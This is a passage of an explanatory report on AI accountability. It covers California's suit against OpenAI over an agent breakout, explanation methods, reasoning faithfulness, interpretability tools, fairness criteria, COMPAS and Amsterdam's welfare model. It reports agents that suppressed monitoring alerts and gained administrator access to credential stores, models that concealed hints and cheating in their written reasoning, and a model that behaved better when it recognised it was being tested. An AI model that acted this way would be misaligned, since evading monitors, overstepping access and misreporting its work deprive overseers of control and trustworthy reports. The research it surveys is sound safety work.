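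The state also uses OpenAI's later disclosures to argue that the danger has continued since July. Boone reports that the complaint cites an OpenAI announcement from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

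In its nuisance claim, the state argues that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment threatened the public, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". This claim does not depend on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The state lists other incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. According to Stanciuc, it also alleges that agents gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores the company's passwords and keys. California has previously won a nuisance case against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. Whether nuisance law applies to AI testing is a new question, and no court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

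OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes the claim of cooperation and has complained about redacted documents.

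Other companies have had similar problems. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 12 November, four advocacy groups also used the older law when they filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Similar problems at other companies may make it unfair to sue only OpenAI, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI's testing was unsafe.

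Under the older laws, California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. The state also doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. But the fines under the older laws are smaller. At $2,500 per violation, a court would have to find 400 violations to reach the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

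### Did disclosure help?

Supporters of disclosure can fairly say that the state built much of its case from OpenAI's own statements. It would be much harder to accuse the company of misrepresenting its safeguards if it had never described them, and Hugging Face might have had to make its case alone if OpenAI had said nothing about the attack.

However, little of this evidence is known to have come from SB 53. OpenAI announced the attack though no law required it to, and it told the attorney general's office about its more than 80 losses of control only after the state had begun to investigate. The state may hold other incident reports, since those sent to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential. But Bonta says the true extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency".

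The lawsuit could also discourage the openness it relies on. A company's lawyers may now advise it to publish fewer specific assurances and frank studies of what its monitoring misses. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, since a developer cannot avoid SB 53 by saying nothing, although it can still write a vague framework.

The law had been in force for less than seven months when the attack happened, and OpenAI's framework was about two months old. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that much depends on decisions California has not yet made, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. A more detailed framework would have made OpenAI's promises easier to check, but it would not have helped with a problem OpenAI had not noticed, because a developer can report only what it knows. Members of the public can also report incidents,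 but they may not learn of one until after the harm has occurred.

OpenAI's proposed amendment matters because a duty to monitor models during training would regulate conduct directly, whether or not a company had promised such monitoring in its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20%. A developer that committed to monitoring in its own framework would bear that overhead while its rivals did not, but a legal duty would apply to them all.

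## Do explanations show what a model is doing?

OpenAI's monitoring system reads the reasoning that agents write before they act, so it can catch a bad plan only if the agents write it down. Similarly, when a bank tells an applicant why its model refused her, the explanation may not match what the model did. Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it, and methods that work for a small loan model may reveal little about a chatbot.

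### Checking explanations against the model

Explanations are hard to check, since anyone who already knew why the model gave its answer would not need one. Researchers can still catch explanations that cannot be right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. If a model identifies a bird in a photograph, the map might highlight the beak and wings.

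The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score *S* would change if each pixel *x* became slightly brighter:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

For a toy model with two pixels and the score *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the map is the two weights, (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a model with different weights has a different map. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that any useful map should also depend on the model's weights, so they damaged some models to see whether the maps changed.

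In one test, researchers replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers, one layer at a time, until the models could no longer recognise anything. Saliency maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, however many layers the researchers randomised. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a model could only memorise wrong answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A doctor who used such a method on a model trained with randomly assigned diagnoses might see a plausible map and trust it.

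The bad maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines the shapes in any picture. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel, which misleads in a similar way. A black pixel has a brightness of 0, so its importance is 0 whatever the gradient. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the map can highlight only the digit, even if the model has learned nothing about digits.

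Later work partly vindicated the methods that failed the random-weights test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to name, and the maps looked different from those of a random model. This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation responds to what a model has learned, at least in simple pictures where researchers know what the map should highlight, which they do not know for most real images.

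Methods for explaining decisions about people often contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that 84% had met such contradictions in their daily work.

Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a bank's model raises an applicant's score as income rises to $60,000 but ignores any income above that. For an applicant who earns $100,000, LIME varies her income slightly and the score doesn't change, so it gives income almost no weight. SHAP replaces her income with those of other applicants, many of whom earn less than $60,000, so it attributes much of her score to income. Both results are true, but they measure different things, and a bank that reports only one is choosing which explanation she gets.

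*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often, with a setting that lets the developer control how much they agree. This would help the bank avoid choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The paper doesn't argue for or against the general value of such explanations, and presents them as one signal to use alongside other checks.

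A company can also use explanations to deceive an inspector. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to make a biased model look unbiased in explanations from both methods. Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer have since developed ways to detect this deception and defend against it. An inspector who has only the company's explanations and cannot run the model can't use such a defence.

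### Whether explanations help people decide

Rudin argues for readable models on the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but some people had a model that used two facts about each apartment and others had one that used eight. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the predicted price.

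People who saw the formula that used two facts were better at predicting the model's price, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. Seeing the formula also made people worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded participants.

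This result weakens the argument for showing a formula to someone who has to make a quick decision. It weakens Rudin's broader argument less, because an auditor with a week to examine the formula might well have found the fault in how it valued bathrooms. The participants were also laypeople, and a professional valuer might have done better.

A chatbot's explanations can cause over-reliance, where people accept advice they should have rejected. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation giving supporting details, and whether it cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether its answer was right or wrong. People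 relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

This effect does more harm when the model is less reliable. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Out of 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, people will accept nine more correct answers and one more wrong one. If the model is right only half the time, they will accept five more of each.

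Some explanations reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. People were less likely to accept bad advice when the explanation made checking the answer easier than solving the maze. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because a mistake crosses a wall. A loan officer who sees that income contributed 0.4 to a score has no comparable check, because the explanation doesn't show whether the applicant would repay. She could, however, use the bank's records to check a statement that the applicant missed two payments.

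### What written reasoning leaves out

The steps that a language model writes before its answer seem to avoid these problems because they come from the model itself. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer key hidden in the file. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

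Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One hint told the model that it had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a computer system. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%, so both models usually left out the information that a monitor would most want to see. Further training on difficult problems at first made Claude mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

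Anthropic also trained models on tasks where they could earn a high score by cheating. The models learned to cheat on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the tasks they mentioned cheating less than 2% of the time. These models and tasks are from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

A model's use of a hint is unusually easy to hide, because the model can use it without working anything out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a model had to write out its steps to succeed, it had much more trouble hiding a harmful aim. Written reasoning should therefore be better at exposing a complicated attack than a small bias in a loan decision. But this advantage shrinks as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down, as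 Anthropic has found with Claude Mythos 5.2.

Another way to catch false reasoning is to ask a model two questions that cannot have the same answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases where a model answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was inconsistent in this way in 13% of cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in 0.04% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

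Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly honest on one test and mostly secretive on the other. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, reviews research that helps explain the gap. In earlier experiments, researchers cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether its answer changed, and the results varied with the model and the task. Other researchers distinguish faithfulness (whether the written steps are the real ones) from monitorability (whether a reader can find what matters in them). The steps a model writes can all be real and still leave out the decisive one. A company that reports a single honesty score for its model's reasoning should therefore say which test it used.

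### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Researchers who look inside the model have had their own trouble with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's activity into features people can label. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) then compared them with a much simpler tool on a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful.

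The simpler tool was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and flags a request if the total is high enough. The researchers trained it on about 4,000 labelled requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They tested it on 3,850 others, some of which used types of jailbreak (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. Given one harmful and one harmless request picked at random from this second set, the probe would rank the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.

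No single autoencoder feature did as well as the linear probe. A combination of five or more came close but transferred less well to the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a few readable features to capture the idea of harmful intent and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. The autoencoders also lost information. A probe trained on their reconstructed activations scored about 0.04 or 0.05 lower on the new requests than one trained on the originals.

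The one way the autoencoders helped was by revealing a flaw in the team's data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature for question marks was good at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. The team cleaned up the formatting before making the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

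Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's choice of task. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe when researchers have plenty of labelled examples, so the result is weak evidence about whether the features are real. He thinks interpretability should help most when no suitable examples exist. Suppose every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. Researchers who train a probe to recognise nurses cannot tell from these biographies whether it has learned the profession or the gender. If they can see a separate feature for each, they could remove gender and keep the profession.

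That is a fair description of what the tools ought to be good for, but there is little evidence for it. Marks concedes that in his team's experiment with such biographies, deleting gendered words also worked well. The DeepMind researchers replied that several of their other attempts had failed too, and that good uses would have been easier to find if autoencoders were as powerful as people had hoped. They decided to give the method lower priority but not to abandon it.

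In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of a model's activity from the wrong features.

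They also used the idea behind the 2018 image tests to compare trained autoencoders with versions whose features they had partly fixed at random. On a standard measure of how easily people or software can describe the features, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Experiments that change a feature and observe what the model does, such as the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", provide better evidence, but only for the features tested.

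### From full explanation to useful tools

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that a nearly complete account of how a large model works "still feel[s] far out of reach". The team now prefers to pick a practical problem, try the simplest method first, and judge a tool by whether it solves the problem.

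Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in some safety tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did not improve on this simple method. The result showed that the 0% was misleading, although the 8% does not measure how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with real users, since changing its activity could have side effects.

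Some researchers think the field gave up on full explanation too early. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons looked confusing mainly because early models were flawed and the tools for studying them were weak. The classic example of a confusing neuron is one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of one image model easy to interpret. He says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

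If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model directly and avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce. But he calls the idea a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Korznikov and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because people can find a convincing description for something the model does not use. Cammarata's claim would be much stronger if descriptions of neurons let researchers predict how a model would behave in situations they had not tested.

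Anthropic has moved in the same direction as DeepMind. For years, its interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within six to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

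Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations can include made-up details. Investigators studying one incident can check suspicious descriptions by other means, but a monitor that covers millions of conversations produces too many to check that way.

Even a fairly accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations out of a million involve misconduct by the model, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine. Investigators could still use those alerts to decide where to look first. But a company that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block ones without misconduct, and it would miss ten that did involve it.

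### An accurate reason for an unlawful decision

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant credit and accurately explains that her postcode lowered her score. Even if she understands the explanation, she still does not know whether the refusal was legal. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and also forbids them to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. A bank can state its reasons correctly and still have discriminated illegally, in which case the explanation may be useful evidence against it.

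An explanation does not reverse a decision. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but not to a new decision. EU data protection law goes further for some fully automated decisions by letting people demand human involvement and contest the result, though the reviewer may still reach the same answer.

Laws that require companies to give reasons seldom specify how to work them out. If two equally respectable explanation methods disagree, one identifying income as the main factor and the other postcode, a bank could report income, and a regulator would have to examine the model to object. In hiring, explanations can also come too late. An applicant may learn that software rejected her because it misread her employment dates, but by then the employer may have filled the job.

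## Do fairness criteria track the harm?

Fairness criteria can show that a bank refuses one group too often, which an explanation of a single refusal cannot. But a system can pass one criterion and fail another, and a system that passes them all can still hurt many people.

### Why the criteria conflict

In the earlier example, 90% of the people the lender approved in each group would repay, but it approved a smaller share of the good borrowers in group B. Suppose the lender improves its model until it approves 75% of good borrowers in both groups, while precision stays at 90%. The model would still fail equalized odds. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula that explains why.

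Take a group of *N* applicants. A share *p* of them would repay, which is the group's base rate. The lender approves a share TPR (the true positive rate) of these good borrowers, so it makes TPR × *p* × *N* good loans. It also approves a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the people who would not repay, which adds FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* bad loans. PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision. At a PPV of 90%, the lender makes one bad loan for every nine good ones, and in general it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV bad loans for each good one. Therefore

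FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × *p* × *N*

and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *N* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With the same PPV and TPR in both groups, only the base rates of 60% and 40% differ:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 12.5%
- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 5.6%

The lender could close this gap by approving more applicants in group B who would default, until their approval rate also reached 12.5%. But then only 80% of the people it approved in group B would repay, so it would fail predictive parity. The conflict disappears if the base rates match or if the lender never approves anyone who would default.

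In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a companion result about three conditions for systems that give each person a probability. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 80% of the people who get a score of 80% in each group have the predicted property. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who lack it.

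Suppose a calibrated model scores every loan applicant as having either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying. In a group of 300 where 60% would repay, 200 people score 80% and 100 score 20%. In a group of 300 where 40% would repay, 100 people score 80% and 200 score 20%. Applicants who would repay have an average score of 73% in the first group and 60% in the second, even though a given score means the same chance of repayment in both.

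Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. A system can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds. The result applies to human judgment as well as software.

The conflict can be small in practice. If the lender's base rates were 42% and 40%, for example, its false positive rates would be 6.0% and 5.6%. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that in tests on 18 real datasets, researchers who accepted small gaps found many models that nearly met several conflicting criteria. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore measures how far a system departs from each criterion rather than treating fairness as all or nothing.

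Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can achieve both predictive parity and equal error rates if people change their behaviour in response to it. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if it makes the groups' base rates equal. This is more plausible when the rule predicts a behaviour, such as paying taxes on time, than when it predicts a disease, such as cancer.

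### Two measurements of COMPAS

In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was fair. The dispute concerned Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The figures below are for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, with a score above 4 out of 10 counted as high risk. The base rates come from Chouldechova and the other figures from ProPublica's analysis.

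| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on this criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share whom police arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% | |
| False positive rate: share at high risk among people with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% | ProPublica |
| False negative rate: share at low risk among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% | ProPublica |
| Precision: share with a new arrest among people at high risk | 63% | 59% | Northpointe |

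ProPublica's best-known finding was that Black defendants with no new arrest were 1.9 times as likely as similar white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe and several academics replied that the label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races. Both claims were right, and Chouldechova's formula shows how they are connected. Given each group's base rate, precision and true positive rate (72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants), the formula produces false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found a significant gap at 7 as well.

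Chouldechova also worked out how such a gap turns into unequal punishment. Suppose people at high risk spend 60 days in jail before trial and everyone else spends 10. Among people who would not be arrested again, the average difference between Black and white defendants is

(60 − 10) × (0.449 − 0.235) = 10.7 days

Northpointe's measure would not reveal this burden. But equalizing the error rates could make a high-risk label mean, say, a 70% chance of a new arrest for one race and 50% for the other, which would give a judge a reason to treat the same label differently depending on race.

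Some researchers see the conflict as an argument for measurement, because it makes officials state which kind of unfairness they consider worse. Green (2021) considers that too narrow in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. A perfect predictor would satisfy both sides' criteria and still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because their base rate is higher. Green attributes the higher rate to past and present discrimination, and wants governments to reduce the inequalities behind it and make an unfavourable score less damaging.

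In Chouldechova's calculation, the average difference would fall from almost 11 days to about one if people at high risk spent 15 days in jail instead of 60, with no change to the software. A developer cannot shorten jail time, and a government would have to weigh doing so against any crimes committed by people it released. But officials need the error rates to know how large the burden is, so measuring them is still useful despite the impossibility results.

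### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam deliberately chose the fairness criterion for Smart Check, a model its welfare department began developing in 2019 to decide which benefit applications an investigator should examine. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how reporters tested the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals.

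Amsterdam took most of the precautions that experts recommend. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city used a model whose scores people could trace to 15 facts about each applicant. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and consulted outside experts and benefit recipients.

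An investigator can demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home, so the city decided to spread wrongful investigations evenly. Its criterion was the number of people wrongly flagged in each group, divided by everyone in that group. The original model failed:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
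| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

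To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite for cases that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

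In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €535,000.

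The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 of 800 women, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating.

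The tests worked as a warning, since the city found the problem before adopting the model permanently. But dropping the model did not end the bias. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the city's own analysis found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a comment on the case, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) recommends judging such a system by whether its outcomes are better overall than those of the existing process, and compensating people it misclassifies. He thinks many definitions of fairness rest on a false intuition that every disparity could be zero. Judging the system by its overall outcomes would still require officials to decide how many wrongful investigations to accept for each correct one.

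### Equality that leaves people worse off

Checking overall outcomes can also expose levelling down, the term *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses for making a system more equal by treating some people worse. The paper's main example is a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it catches 90 of 100 future cases among white patients but only 70 of 100 among Black patients. By flagging more Black patients, a hospital could catch 80 of their 100 cases, though this would also lead to some unnecessary scans.

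If the hospital could not catch more than 80 of the Black patients' cancers without too many false alarms, it could still reach equal opportunity by flagging fewer white patients until it caught only 80 of their cancers too. This would close the gap, but the hospital would miss ten more cancers without helping any Black patients.

This can happen because most group criteria require equality without setting a level. Catching 80% of cases in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, and so does catching 20%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that is equal enough. Often they lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions that the model is least sure about in both groups, which helps one group and harms the other.

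Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The tools narrowed the gaps between groups by improving results for the disadvantaged group and worsening them for the other. An earlier study of image-recognition models found that most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit can report a real improvement in fairness while the model gets worse for everyone. Publishing only the gap would hide this, so an audit report should include each group's rate.

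Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the system had to catch at least 80% of cases in each group, the hospital could stop after improving care for Black patients. The researchers object only to losses that help nobody else. Their objection doesn't apply to a health programme with 1,000 places, where giving one to a sicker patient takes it from someone else but benefits the sicker patient.

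A 2022 legal settlement shows that levelling down is also a problem outside the laboratory. Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to reduce differences by race and gender in who sees housing advertisements on its platforms. For each advertisement, Meta compares each group's share of views with its expected share. If women are expected to receive 50% of the views but receive 60%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Meta had to keep the gender gap below 10 points for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

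Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement counts views rather than people. Meta could comply by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same women, or by showing it to fewer men. When they ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's correction, the correction reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same budget. Another method, which split the advertiser's budget, cost less and reached more people in every group than Meta's system, so the loss of reach was avoidable.

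### Harms that fall on everyone

Comparing groups cannot reveal a harm that they share equally. Suppose that in each of two groups, 3% of benefit applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. Out of every 1,000 applications, it flags 24 fraudulent ones and 97 honest ones. The model satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though about four out of five applications it flags are honest.

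Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates made a similar objection in March 2022, when it called for an end to Smart Check. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Correcting for nationality could not answer that objection. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and spreading those accusations equally across racial groups would not have made them acceptable. A limit on the error rate would address this harm, but a fairness criterion would not. Neither would help if the system's purpose were harmful, as with the cameras that pick out a persecuted minority.

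### Models with no single decision to measure

A lender's model makes one kind of decision, so an auditor knows what to count. But the same chatbot may assess a job application, summarise a medical record and draft an email. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can make such a model fair across all its uses, even by a single criterion. They base this on how the models work, not on a mathematical proof.

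The same fact can be irrelevant in one use and essential in another. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing such information from a model would make it worse at medicine. It may also be impossible, because the information appears throughout the training text and models can infer a writer's personal characteristics from ordinary online posts. Populations also differ, so a model that meets a fairness criterion in one city may fail it in another.

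Companies also link models together, and two fair models can make an unfair system. Suppose two models each screen everyone who applies for a job, and each selects half of the men and half of the women. Applicants get an interview only if both models select them. If the models select the same men but entirely different women, half of the men get interviews and none of the women do.

Later tests support the argument that fairness depends on the use. *HALF* (2025), a method that gives more weight to bias in uses where it does more harm, found that models with little bias in one field often had severe bias in another. Results for race and gender can also differ within one task. Gao and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had no reliable racial gap when screening job applications, but advanced women 5.8 percentage points more often than otherwise identical men. An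 auditor who tested only for race would have missed this gender gap, the largest among the 13 models in the study. Adding more criteria has limited benefit, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier impossibility results to any finite list of criteria.

Anthis and colleagues still think testing is worthwhile for a particular use, and they want developers to share data on how people use their models. When an employer screens applicants with a chatbot, there is a single decision to measure, so the usual fairness criteria apply. The employer would have to run that test, or pay someone to, because the developer may not know that its model is screening applicants.

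### The retreat from disparate-impact law

A bad result on a fairness test now carries less legal risk in the United States. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability (liability for unintentional discrimination) "to the maximum degree possible". Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that a federal banking regulator then removed disparate impact from its guidance and suspended its fair-lending examinations until early 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to its lending rules in November 2025.

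The biggest change concerns Title VI, the law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Department of Transportation did the same in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services followed in July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI either, because of a Supreme Court decision, according to the National Law Review. A hospital that used software like the health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs would therefore break the health department's Title VI rules only if it meant to discriminate.

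Workers have more protection. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Workers can still sue, but with less help from the government. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators in September 2025 to close all pending disparate-impact charges. A former administrative judge at the commission told HR Dive that Trump's order violated federal law.

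The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the commission's guidelines leaves a smaller role for fairness measurements. HR Law Watch explains that the department accepts that unequal effects may help to identify intentional discrimination, but not that they alone can establish liability. If courts adopted that view, a rejected applicant could still present a low impact ratio as evidence, but she would also have to show that the employer meant to discriminate. That would be very hard if the gap came from patterns a model had found in old data.

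## Can binding standards be written, checked and enforced?

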